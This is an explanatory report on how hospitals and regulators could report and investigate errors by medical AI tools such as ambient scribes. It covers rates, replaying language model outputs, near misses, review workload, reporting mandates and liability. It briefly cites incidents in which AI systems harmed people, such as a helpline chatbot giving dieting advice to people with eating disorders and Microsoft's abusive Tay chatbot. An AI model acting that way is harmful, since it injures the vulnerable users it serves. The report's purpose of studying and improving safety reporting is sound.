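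Medtronic reviewed sixteen reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed and some to confused users. The company has the recordings and is best placed to check, but it declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders can't tell whether its conclusions are correct.

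### Reports and rates

An invented comparison shows why a count of reports can point to the wrong product. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI scribes:

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of missing allergies | 30 | 10 |
| Notes written | 3,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 notes | 1 | 10 |

Scribe A has three times as many reports as Scribe B but a tenth of the rate. Without the number of notes, which is the exposure denominator, the hospital would probably choose the wrong scribe. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, since the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.4 reports per 100,000 notes for Scribe A and about 4.8 to 18.4 for Scribe B.

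The rate of reports also depends on what share of errors doctors report. Suppose they report 1% of Scribe A's omissions and 20% of Scribe B's, perhaps because B has a button for reporting them. Scribe A would then have made 3,000 omissions (30 ÷ 0.01), or 100 per 100,000 notes. Scribe B would have made 50 (10 ÷ 0.2), or 50 per 100,000. Scribe A would be twice as likely to omit an allergy, even though it had a tenth of the reports per note. A hospital can estimate the share that doctors report by checking a sample of notes itself.

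The denominator also has to fit the error. A scribe can omit an allergy only if the patient mentions one, so an allergy clinic would find more omissions per 1,000 notes than a sports clinic using the same software. Visits in which a patient mentioned an allergy would be a better denominator than all visits. For a navigation system, the better denominator would be operations in which the surgeon used the AI feature, counted separately for each version.

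Some AI faults show up only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If she is healthy, the tool may still be working correctly, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same score and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. A doctor who saw only one of those patients could not have reported the fault.

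For this reason, Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every quarter on significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it. A tool developed with patients in New York may work less well in California, even if no single patient has an event that anyone would report.

### What a report needs to contain

A useful report lets someone who wasn't there test different explanations for the error. The intake form for AI morbidity and mortality reviews covers much of the information needed, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a longer list that includes the tool's stated uncertainty and any correction. The table applies the main items to the penicillin case.

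| What to record | Why it matters | In the penicillin case |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The fault may exist in only one release | The scribe's name and its version on the day of the visit |
| Input | The tool may have received bad information | The recording and transcript, to check that the microphone picked up "penicillin" |
| Output | Someone may have changed it later | The original draft, before the doctor edited it |
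| What the user did | A person may have introduced the error or missed it | The doctor's edits, and whether the colleague read the note |
| Outcome | The error may not have caused the injury | What drug she took, when she took it and when her throat swelled |
| Recurrence | A one-off needs a different response from a pattern | Other visits where the transcript mentions an allergy and the draft doesn't |
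| Exposure denominator | A popular tool attracts more reports | The number of visits in which a patient mentioned an allergy |

The reporter shouldn't have to supply all of this, since the vendor can look up the version and the number of uses. If a hospital's form required all seven items, doctors would probably give up.

It is easy to lose track of which version of an AI device a report is about. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates. According to Ong and colleagues, regulators' databases vary in how well they link a device to its versions, and the same product may have different names in different countries. A researcher could therefore combine reports about two versions that behave differently, or fail to combine reports about the same version.

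Databases made for AI incidents don't necessarily make it easier to show that the AI was the cause. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two public ones, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which cover all industries. The two had only six fields in common. Neither collected enough detail to analyze an incident's causes and context thoroughly.

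A report that blames the AI may still lack the evidence to show that the AI was the cause. One FDA report in the Reuters investigation alleged that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, "wrongly labels fetal structures". To find the problem, an engineer would still need the scan, the label the algorithm assigned and the software version. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report didn't indicate any safety issue.

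### Why a language model's error may not happen again

If an AI image reader misses a tumor, an engineer can usually run the same scan through the same version and get the same result. A language model may produce a different note every time. It writes a word or part of a word at a time, giving each possible next word a score and then choosing among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies:

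probability of a word = exp(its score ÷ *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(score ÷ *T*) for all possible words

*T* is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the model almost always chooses the word with the highest score. Suppose the scribe has reached the allergy line of the note and is choosing between "penicillin" and "none":

| Temperature | "Penicillin" | "None" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
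| Close to 0 | Almost always | Almost never |

If the clinic's scribe ran at a temperature of 1 and the vendor's engineer tested it at 0.5, the error would be about 30 times rarer in the test. At a temperature near zero, she might never see it. Her test would be accurate for her settings but would show very little about the clinic's note.

Vendors can run a scribe at temperature zero permanently, and Li and colleagues used that setting to limit random variation when they classified reports. It doesn't make the answers correct or always identical. When two words have very close scores, small rounding differences between computers can change which one ranks first, and one different word can change the rest of the note.

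The result can also change for reasons other than chance, such as an update since the visit. The scribe may have drawn on an old note in the patient's chart that somebody has since corrected. If the engineer types the conversation instead of playing the recording, she skips the speech recognition, which may be where the error began.

An investigator can prove that the error happened without reproducing it, because the original draft and the recording show that the woman mentioned her allergy and the scribe left it out. To find out why, the investigator also needs the transcript, everything the software sent to the model, the model's version, and settings such as the temperature.

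Replaying the recording is still useful for finding the cause. The engineer can change one thing at a time and count the omissions. Suppose she replays it 1,000 times with the clinic's settings and gets 30 omissions, then removes an instruction to keep notes under 200 words and gets two in another 1,000 replays. The instruction probably contributes to the omissions. She should repeat the test with other recordings, since the change may improve the notes for this conversation but make the notes for others worse.

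Drug safety specialists have a similar but riskier test. If a reaction stops when the patient stops taking a drug and returns when she takes it again, the drug is much more likely to be the cause. But doctors can rarely justify giving a dangerous drug a second time just to find out. If the records of an AI conversation survive, an engineer can replay it as often as she likes without putting the patient at risk.

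### How certain a hospital should be before it reports

Some people would want the hospital to establish the cause before it tells anyone else. Babic and colleagues propose an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report with the FDA, so readers can be more confident that the device or its AI was involved. This would have kept the two deaths among glucose meter users from entering the database as device-related deaths. It would also spare vendors from answering complaints about their software when a doctor had signed the wrong note.

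Drug safety reporting requires only a suspicion that the drug caused harm. US device law is similar and covers deaths and serious injuries that a device *may* have caused or contributed to.

It is better for a hospital to contact the vendor when it suspects the AI was the cause than to wait until it is sure. A hospital often can't establish the cause without the vendor's recording, draft and version history, so requiring it to know the cause first could prevent it from ever finding out. Even a short internal review may last longer than the vendor keeps its recordings.

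Waiting for proof can also hide a pattern. Suppose five hospitals each have a patient who reacts to a drug after an AI scribe drafted the note, and each hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that the scribe left out the allergy. If hospitals report only when they think such an omission is more likely than not, none of them will report. If the five cases are independent, there is an 83% chance that the scribe left out the allergy in at least one (1 − 0.7⁵).

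But most of those reports would be wrong about the scribe, since on average it would be at fault in only 1.5 of the five cases. An investigator can check a suspected omission in a few minutes by comparing the transcript with the draft, if the vendor has kept both. Judging a case is harder with something like TruDi, because the investigator may need the surgeon's account, the scans and the instrument's recorded position.

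The evidence a hospital needs should depend on what it wants to do. A doctor's suspicion is enough to ask the vendor to save its files and look for similar cases. It may also be enough to suspend a tool if the possible harm is severe and staff can safely work without it. But before a hospital tells other hospitals that a product is defective, someone should at least have compared the input with the output.

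The report should state how certain the cause is. Drug safety reviewers grade individual cases with terms such as "possible", "probable" and "certain", and a hospital could do the same. It might first report the penicillin reaction as a possible scribe error, then change that to probable once the vendor finds "penicillin" in the transcript and no allergy in the draft. If the transcript shows that the woman never mentioned penicillin, the hospital should correct the report so that nobody counts the reaction as a scribe error.

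## Whether benign errors and near misses are worth reporting

Most errors in care injure nobody, so a hospital that collects reports only of adverse events misses most of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Reports of harmless errors give a hospital far more to learn from, and it can learn from them before anyone is injured. People also face less blame for harmless errors. Wei and Heim found general agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. A doctor who catches a missing allergy in an AI-drafted note has even less to fear from reporting it, because the software made the mistake and she corrected it.

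Another argument is that harmless and harmful errors have the same causes, so a hospital that corrects the cause of a near miss may prevent an injury. Safety researchers call this the common-cause hypothesis. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* states a strong version of it, in which the same patterns of failure precede near misses and adverse events, and only the presence or absence of a recovery decides the outcome. The invented penicillin case fits, because the near miss and the adverse event began with the same omission. There is an old dispute in industrial safety over whether the hypothesis holds more generally.

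### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. From insurance claims, he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 caused no injury, 29 caused a minor injury and one caused a disabling injury. Safety managers know this as the accident triangle. Bird, who also worked in insurance, later studied about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage.

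*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) argues that the triangle's ratios show how often events happen but not why. The ratios therefore don't establish what many people concluded from them, that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top. A factory may have hundreds of falls on its stairs for every explosion, but handrails won't prevent an explosion. The ratios also vary widely, and German accident records suggested 70,000 near accidents for every death.

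Heinrich had separate evidence about causes. He reviewed more than 50,000 accident reports and found similar causes behind major injuries, minor injuries and accidents that hurt nobody. But he gave each accident only one cause, apparently made all the judgments himself, and didn't check whether others would agree. Later editions of the book left this analysis out, and the 1980 edition, with two co-authors, rejected the idea that the causes were similar. In its figures, electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities. These figures don't settle the matter either, because classifying an accident as electrical doesn't explain why someone touched a live wire.

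### Studies that compared causes

Wright found that most studies claiming to test the hypothesis compared numbers of accidents instead of their causes. One study found no correlation between chemical leaks and injuries that kept workers off the job. This is a good reason not to judge the risk of a leak by counting injuries, but it doesn't show whether leaks and injuries have common causes.

Some critics did examine the causes of the events. A Finnish study compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found a different mix of contributing factors. Organizational problems made up 11% of the factors in the fatal accidents and 7% in the others. Hale, a safety researcher, found that almost all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities unrelated to the chemical process, such as walking around or using the stairs. He thought that only near misses that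 could have become serious were likely to share causes with serious accidents.

Wright's own test used 240 incidents from one British railway company. She sorted them into incidents that killed or injured someone, incidents that damaged property, and near misses. She then assigned 750 causes to them, using 21 categories. Only three categories differed significantly:

| Cause | Share of causes in deaths and injuries | Share of causes in near misses |
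|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors, such as misjudging an unfamiliar problem | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. The other 18 categories may also differ, but 240 incidents were too few to show it. The three differences may also partly reflect who investigated. Managers handled the formal inquiries and were used to citing training and procedures, while Wright investigated the drivers' voluntary reports herself.

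Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, presented a comparison of near misses and accidents at one British railway company to a wider audience. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, examined Dutch cases of trains passing signals at danger and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. The railway evidence is therefore fairly favorable, but much of it comes from the same few researchers.

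Kaplan, Battles and Mercer studied blood transfusion, which is closer to hospital care. In 1998 they examined 371 reported events, graded each near miss by the harm it could have done, and compared its causes with those of events that had done that much harm. They found no significant difference where the harm was serious or minor, but the causes did differ among events with no actual or potential ill effects. Wright warns that they compared only broad categories of cause and used a strict threshold for significance, which made differences harder to find. Still, the result fits Hale's view that a near miss deserves attention when it could have been serious.

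The evidence gives a hospital some reason to investigate an AI near miss, such as a missing allergy that a doctor caught, but much less reason to investigate a benign error, such as a misspelled street name.

### Near misses that look like successes

People can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss if nobody examines it. The doctor who remembers the penicillin allergy may decide that checking the scribe's drafts works well, although she caught the omission only because she happened to remember the conversation. If a pharmacist's routine check had caught it, that would be better evidence that the clinic can catch the next omission.

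A near-miss report should include what could have happened and what prevented it. For example, "Doctor added a penicillin allergy from memory; no other check would have caught it" identifies a weakness the clinic can fix, while "Allergy missing from draft, corrected" makes the event sound like a success.

### More reports than anyone can investigate

Hospitals have already tried asking staff to report almost everything. In England, falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the national reporting system. Hospitals know a lot about why patients fall, so another report of an ordinary fall adds little, but someone still has to process it.

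Kaveh Shojania, a patient safety researcher in Toronto, wrote about the limits of incident reporting in *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems* (2008) and discussed them again in AHRQ's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011). The interviewer, Robert Wachter, said his own hospital received 15,000 incident reports a year. Shojania said weeks or months could pass before an important report reached the right person. By then, the staff might have forgotten what happened, or nobody might know whom to ask. For an AI error, the vendor may also have deleted the recording.

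Handling reports is also expensive. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look at Incident Reporting Systems* (2009) estimated that writing, reading, analyzing and acting on them costs one hospital $1.6 million a year. At the assumed rate of $60 an hour, that would pay for about 13 full-time employees. The national estimate was 40 million hours for 30 million reports, or 80 minutes each.

Error reports often lead to no changes. According to The Journalist's Resource, the federal inspectors' 2012 study found 40 harm events that staff had reported. Hospitals investigated 28 of them and changed their policies after five. In the inspectors' later study, most of the events they could assess also led to no improvement. All of these events harmed patients, so reports of harmless errors probably lead to changes even less often.

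Shojania thought that fixing problems was harder than collecting reports. Problems such as poor communication need the whole hospital's effort, he said, and a hospital probably wouldn't make that effort even 40 times a year. If managers urge staff to report more and then fix nothing, people become demoralized and stop reporting.

Shojania said that "harm isn't necessarily the issue" in deciding what a hospital can learn from an incident, so his criticism isn't an argument for collecting only adverse events. He accepted that hospitals have an ethical duty to investigate injuries. But a hospital may learn more about its defenses from a wrong-patient error that does no damage than from a common fall that breaks a hip. He wanted someone knowledgeable to read at least a brief description of each incident within 24 to 48 hours and decide how much work it deserved.

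### One fault in many notes

The case for collecting benign errors is stronger with AI software because everyone using a given version is exposed to the same faults. If one nurse misspells a street and a nurse in another city writes the wrong dose, the mistakes are probably unrelated, but one fault in an AI scribe could produce both. For example, speech recognition that replaces unfamiliar words with more common ones that sound similar might change the name of a street in one note and, in another, change hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, to hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

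Wright's thesis describes a similar problem on the railways. When a train passes a signal at danger, the railway may record no potential for harm if the track layout there rules out a collision. The driver could make the same mistake for the same reason at another signal and hit a train. Where an AI error falls in a note can be just as much a matter of luck.

An engineer can also test whether two AI errors share a cause, which is much harder with railway accidents. She can replace the street name the scribe got wrong with "hydroxyzine", play the new sentence to the scribe many times in different voices, and count the errors. If the scribe gets the drug right every time, the street name was probably a separate problem. One report of a benign error could therefore lead her to a dangerous fault before it affects a prescription.

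Shojania thought hospitals had the most to gain from pooling reports about equipment, because a badly designed infusion pump may cause the same trouble everywhere and no hospital can redesign it alone. The same is true of an AI scribe. A hospital that can't do anything useful with 50 reports of misspelled street names could pass them to the vendor, which can use them.

Errors that look alike may have different causes. An AI scribe might omit one allergy because the patient turned away from the microphone and another because the language model shortened the note. If an analyst records both as "missing allergy" and the vendor fixes only the microphone problem, the hospital may wrongly think both causes have been fixed.

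Benign errors can also draw attention to the wrong part of the software. Misspellings are easy to see, so they may dominate the reports and lead the vendor to work on speech recognition while the omissions that put patients at risk go unnoticed.

### Twenty errors a week

An invented clinic shows what the choice costs. Its AI scribe makes 20 errors a week, and 1% of them harm someone.

| | Report only harm | Report every error |
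|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 0.2 | 20 |
| Average wait for a report | 5 weeks | Less than a day |
| Review time at half an hour each | 6 minutes a week | 10 hours a week |
| Reports a year | About 10 | 1,040 |

Ten hours is a quarter of one person's working week. At the 80 minutes per report implied by The Health Care Blog's figures, the same reports would take nearly 27 hours, though that estimate includes writing each report and acting on it.

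The extra reports are most useful when the software changes. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes five of the 20 weekly errors, and 1% of the errors from this fault cause harm. If the clinic reports every error, it will have about five examples of the fault after a week, compared with an average wait of 20 weeks for the first example if it reports only harm. With a new release every 13 weeks, there is about a 52% chance (0.99⁶⁵) that the fault will harm nobody before the next version arrives. In that case, a clinic that reports only harm would learn nothing about the fault, which might remain in the next version.

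In practice, staff will report only some of the errors. If they report one in ten, the clinic will receive two reports a week and spend an hour reviewing them. Under the harm-only rule, it would wait almost a year for each report. Underreporting therefore makes the workload easier to manage, and it makes reports of harmless errors more important because reports of harm are so rare.

### Ways to reduce the work

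The clinic doesn't have to spend half an hour on every report. The table compares several ways of handling the 20 reports, assuming that software can sort them into six groups, that a person can read a short description in one minute, and that four of the errors could plausibly have caused harm.

| Method | Time a week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 20 in full | 10 hours | Reviewers may fall behind or tire |
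| Review four chosen at random | 2 hours | An 80% chance of missing any particular serious report |
| Let software group them and review one from each group | 3 hours | A group may contain errors with different causes |
| Read all 20 briefly and review the four that could plausibly have caused harm | 2 hours 20 minutes | The reader may misjudge what could cause harm |

A one-click flag mainly saves the doctor's time. Joyce and colleagues see such buttons as an early warning for outputs that seem inaccurate or strange. A click doesn't explain what was wrong, so the button should also save the draft, the transcript and the software version, and offer an optional box for a short comment. The clinic should interpret the totals with care. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) points out that simple counts can't show whether safety is getting worse or staff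 are reporting more.

A clinic could check a random sample of the reports it set aside as benign. If a reviewer reads ten of these each month and finds a wrong dose among them, the clinic needs to change how it sorts reports.

Grouping reports by machine has become more practical since 2011, when Shojania suggested that data-mining software might help people find patterns in thousands of reports. A language model could group "wrong road", "address misspelled" and "street name changed" as the same kind of error. It could also missort reports, so a person should look at several examples before deciding that a group has a single cause. The grouping should be based on the transcript and version as well as the doctor's description.

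The last method in the table depends on judging potential harm, which Wright's experience suggests is difficult. When a confidential railway reporting system asked staff to rate what could have happened, they rated a third of the reported incidents as potentially fatal. Some may have imagined every safeguard failing at once, or exaggerated so that someone would take the report seriously. The system's administrators then tried their own rating scale, which proved unreliable. If the clinic also put a third of its reports in the serious category, it would review about seven a week. This would take just under four hours including the first reading, still less than half the time needed to review everything.

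AI makes this judgment harder because almost any benign error could be dangerous if the same fault affected a drug name, so a cautious reader might send every misspelling for full review. The clinic can avoid this by assessing each group of similar errors once. When the first few reports of misspelled street names arrive, the vendor tests whether the fault also changes drug names and doses. If it does, the whole group becomes urgent. Otherwise, the clinic can count later examples without investigating them until the software changes, when the vendor should repeat the test.

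A sensible arrangement for the clinic would combine these methods. Doctors flag any error with one click, software groups the flags, and a person reads each flag within two days. Adverse events and near misses with the potential for serious harm go to full review without waiting for a group to form. The other flags go to the vendor, and the clinic tells the doctors about any corrections that follow.

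The clinic should keep reports of benign errors even if nobody reviews them in full. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, far more than its staff could search for patterns. Software can search such an archive quickly. If the scribe writes a dangerous dose next year, an investigator could search the old reports for the same kind of substitution and find out which version of the scribe first made it. Keeping the reports requires the clinic or its vendor to store more patients' conversations, so they should set a date for deleting them.

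## Whether reporting should be compulsory and reports public

Whether reporting is compulsory and whether reports are public are separate choices, although people often argue about them as if they were one proposal. American pilots report to NASA voluntarily, yet anyone can search the reports once NASA has removed the names. US hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths that a medical device may have caused, but the agency removes the hospital's name before publishing anything. A government could also require AI vendors to report errors to a regulator that keeps the reports confidential.

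Some common objections apply only to compulsory reporting or only to publication. For example, a duty to report creates paperwork whether or not the reports are published, and publication can embarrass a hospital even if it reported voluntarily.

A regulator could also make reports public to different degrees, by publishing each account in full, only the product and the type of error, or only a yearly total. A total would be of little use to the hypothetical woman who reacted to penicillin, but the product's name would let her ask whether the clinic had heard about earlier omissions.

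### What hospitals, doctors, manufacturers and patients want

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI favor voluntary reports that hide the hospital's identity, partly because they think this will make new rules less likely and so protect innovation. They also claim in their guidance that voluntary reporting can promote accountability, but nobody can hold an unnamed hospital to account. Supporters of compulsory reporting reply that a voluntary system receives the fewest reports from the firms and hospitals with the most to hide.

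In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how it should monitor AI devices in real use, and MedTech Dive reported that it received more than 100. The FDA asked mainly about measuring performance, but some of the comments also covered reporting. One was the *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), from the American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organizations.

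| Organization | What it supports | What it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| AdvaMed, a device industry group | Using existing quality rules, with more monitoring for riskier devices | "Duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements |
| Medical Device Manufacturers Association | Special monitoring only in special circumstances | The same requirements for every AI device |
| AHA | AI-specific details in device reports, and monitoring duties for manufacturers | Extending the monitoring standards to administrative tools and clinical decision support |
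| American College of Surgeons | Monitoring by vendors | Making surgeons and other clinicians responsible for it |
| Light Collective, a patient group | Transparent monitoring that counts extra visits, delays and distress | Relying on measures that miss these burdens |

The manufacturers' association argued that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale. But a locked model can still perform worse if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

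The AHA pointed out that the FDA's current form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, with no details specific to AI. It suggested also recording whether the algorithm's results remain stable and whether the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. These details would make device reports more useful, but they wouldn't help with most American ambient scribes, which aren't devices.

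Nearly three months later, the American Hospital Association told the federal health department that separate AI regulation could duplicate existing rules and cause confusion (*AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care*, 2026). It again asked for vendor standards. It opposed compulsory cybersecurity requirements for hospitals and preferred voluntary practices.

The AHA says hospitals can't easily see inside AI products and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. This is a good reason to make vendors investigate faults, but a weaker reason to excuse hospitals from reporting injuries, because the vendor may never hear about an injury unless the hospital reports it.

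The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has asked lawmakers to mandate safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for mental health chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. Healthcare NOW Radio's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* adds that the AMA is particularly concerned about children and adolescents. The request doesn't cover the AI tools that doctors use.

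Patients who wrote to the FDA cared more about what they would be told. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective said patients experience an AI failure as extra tests or confusion about why their care has changed. A rule limited to deaths and serious injuries would miss most of these effects. Dan Noyes, who works on health care AI and has a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI affects their care and when a vendor updates the model. The National Health Council, a coalition of patient organizations, asked the agency to oversee AI devices throughout their use.

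Hospitals and surgeons would therefore give most of the work to vendors, while device makers would rather keep the existing rules. Similar reluctance appeared in an earlier FDA consultation, covered in Citeline's *Hospitals Prefer Existing Mechanisms To Report Device Safety Issues, Says AHA*. The AHA warned against a duplicate reporting system, and a trade group for imaging equipment makers blamed repair companies for not passing on information about failures.

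### What other industries show

The best evidence that a duty to report can change behavior comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim, who compared nine American industries, cite a study by Kesari of laws that require companies to report breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have improved their security because they knew they would have to report a failure. The study is persuasive because it measured consumer complaints rather than companies' own reports, which could rise because of either more breaches or better compliance.

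The same study shows that the wording of a duty matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers have also exploited vague rules. When federal investigators asked about defects, manufacturers denied that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for those same problems. A scribe vendor could similarly call a missing allergy a "documentation issue".

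Voluntary reporting can also work very well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, although reporting is mostly voluntary. But a bird strike often leaves a mark on the plane, and few people would blame the pilot for it. An allergy missing from a patient's note is harder to notice, and the doctor who signed the note may fear blame.

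NASA's confidential system also depends on conditions that AI firms may not share. The FAA involved airlines and workers early in the planning and runs some of its other voluntary programs with labor unions. AI developers have almost no unions, and they compete partly by keeping technical details secret. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, but few railroads joined. Wei and Heim therefore doubt that aviation is a reliable model for AI.

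Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. This supports the AHA's warning about duplication, though one shared form would solve more of the problem than having no duty to report. A duty can also discourage reports inside a hospital. Wei and Heim cite research showing that staff fear reprisals even for internal reports if the hospital must later give their names to the government. A law could reduce this fear by requiring the hospital to report the event without naming the employee.

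Reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI are too new to have produced comparable evidence. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted them, and the EU had yet to apply its rules. Their comparison does not weigh the costs of reporting systems against the benefits.

### How well manufacturers and hospitals meet existing duties

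US device law gives manufacturers 30 days to report most serious events. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked how often manufacturers met that deadline in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, the researchers examined more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, including 13,587 reports of deaths and about 1.55 million of injuries.

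| When the FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Late | 13.6% |
| More than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event (included in the late reports) | 9.1% |
| Late, or with missing or invalid dates | Nearly 30% |

HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) gives the figure for very late reports, and Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025) gives the combined figure. At least 70% of all reports demonstrably arrived on time. Reports with bad dates may have as well, although some headlines implied that a third of all reports were late.

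A delay of more than 180 days would matter a great deal for AI, because a vendor that updates its software every 13 weeks would have released about two new versions before the FDA heard about the fault. Enforcement might help quickly because three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025).

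The study could measure delays only in reports that manufacturers eventually filed, and the research Kenner covered found that manufacturers had left out thousands of events. Hospitals also underreport. Those in the federal inspectors' study had reported only a third of the captured harm events that they were required to report to an outside authority.

Even so, the duty brings in a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. Some would probably report without the law, but it seems unlikely that all would.

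Comparisons of compulsory and voluntary reporting in the same health system are much harder to find. *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India* describes a marked rise in reports after new device rules took effect in 2017. But the national program also introduced easier ways to report, so the rise can't be attributed to the rules alone. The program analyzed only about 1,930 events between July 2015 and October 2019, and nearly half of them involved heart stents.

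Many health workers never report device problems. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the two figures come from different but overlapping sets of studies. The surveys don't show whether a legal duty would have led more health workers to report, since some may not have known how.

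Compulsory reporting also can't capture errors that nobody recognizes. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about standalone medical software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. Unnoticed errors may partly explain the low number. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial arguing that regulators should actively look for device problems in data from routine care and use submitted reports as a supplement.

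### What happens when AI failures become public

The AI Incident Database already publishes accounts of AI failures in every industry. Sean McGregor started it in the hope that AI developers would learn from one another's accidents, as airlines do. But aviation databases contain the findings of professional investigators, while the AI Incident Database is built largely from news reports. Anyone can submit an article through its website, and editors decide whether to include it. One entry concerns a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders.

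Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, and 4,743 related reports, to learn what developers and the organizations using the AI had done after each failure became public. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from either group.

The researchers found 163 tagged reports about 48 incidents but, after reading them, counted only five official responses that the organization responsible had made on its own initiative. (The paper gives the total as 64 at one point, but its other figures fit 163.) The five included statements from Microsoft about its abusive chatbot Tay and from Google about historical images made by Gemini. The organizations promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

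Other tagged reports quoted companies replying to journalists or regulators, often by blaming the user or another firm. In one health care case, a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson said customers had been able to tailor the model to their own practice.

Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. The same organization had developed and used the AI in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. The responses to these incidents came from victims, schools, lawmakers and others who wanted something done.

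This is weak evidence about how firms behave in general. The database overrepresents stories that interest English-language journalists, and a few editors submitted many of the articles. A vendor might also have called the affected hospital and corrected the fault without a public statement. But Richards and colleagues show that companies often give little public explanation after being named in the news.

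An official register could do better if vendors had to add what they found and what they changed. It would also cover events that never make the news, such as a penicillin reaction at one clinic. The register should include how much each product is used.

### What a report could reveal in court

Suppose the clinic writes an honest account of the woman's penicillin reaction, saying that the doctor signed the note after ten seconds and that two colleagues had complained in the spring about missing allergies. The signed note would show the omission, but the account would also show that the clinic knew about the fault and kept using the scribe. The woman's lawyer would want to see the account, so the clinic's lawyer might prefer that the clinic had not written it.

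This fear seems to affect reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports, though these doctors might still not find the time. Wei and Heim also warn that firms may keep fewer records if they expect lawyers to use them, so a reporting law should require vendors to preserve the recording, transcript and draft.

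Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider "safe harbors" or other protections from liability, so that hospitals can share information about AI errors with less legal risk. They don't set out the terms. The possible protections differ a great deal in what they would cost the patient:

| Protection | How it could help reporting | What the patient could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers can't use the report as evidence | Staff can be candid about what they did | The clinic's own explanation, though she could still obtain her chart |
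| Regulators and employers can't punish someone for an error she reported promptly | Staff have a reason to report quickly | Little, because she could still sue |
| The clinic or vendor can't be sued for the injury | The organization no longer fears that a report will lead to a claim | Compensation, unless a public fund pays it |

The last protection goes much further than reporting requires. It would also weaken the vendor's reason to prevent the error, as a hold-harmless clause can. Under the other two, the patient keeps her claim but may lack the facts she needs to pursue it. US law already gives the first protection to hospitals' reports to patient safety organizations (PSOs), and the FAA gives pilots a version of the second.

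Patients can reply that they already have too little information. According to Wei and Heim, manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep defects secret. If one patient settles confidentially with the vendor of an AI scribe, the next may never learn that the vendor knew about the fault. A public register would make such secrecy harder, because the event would be on record before anyone settled.

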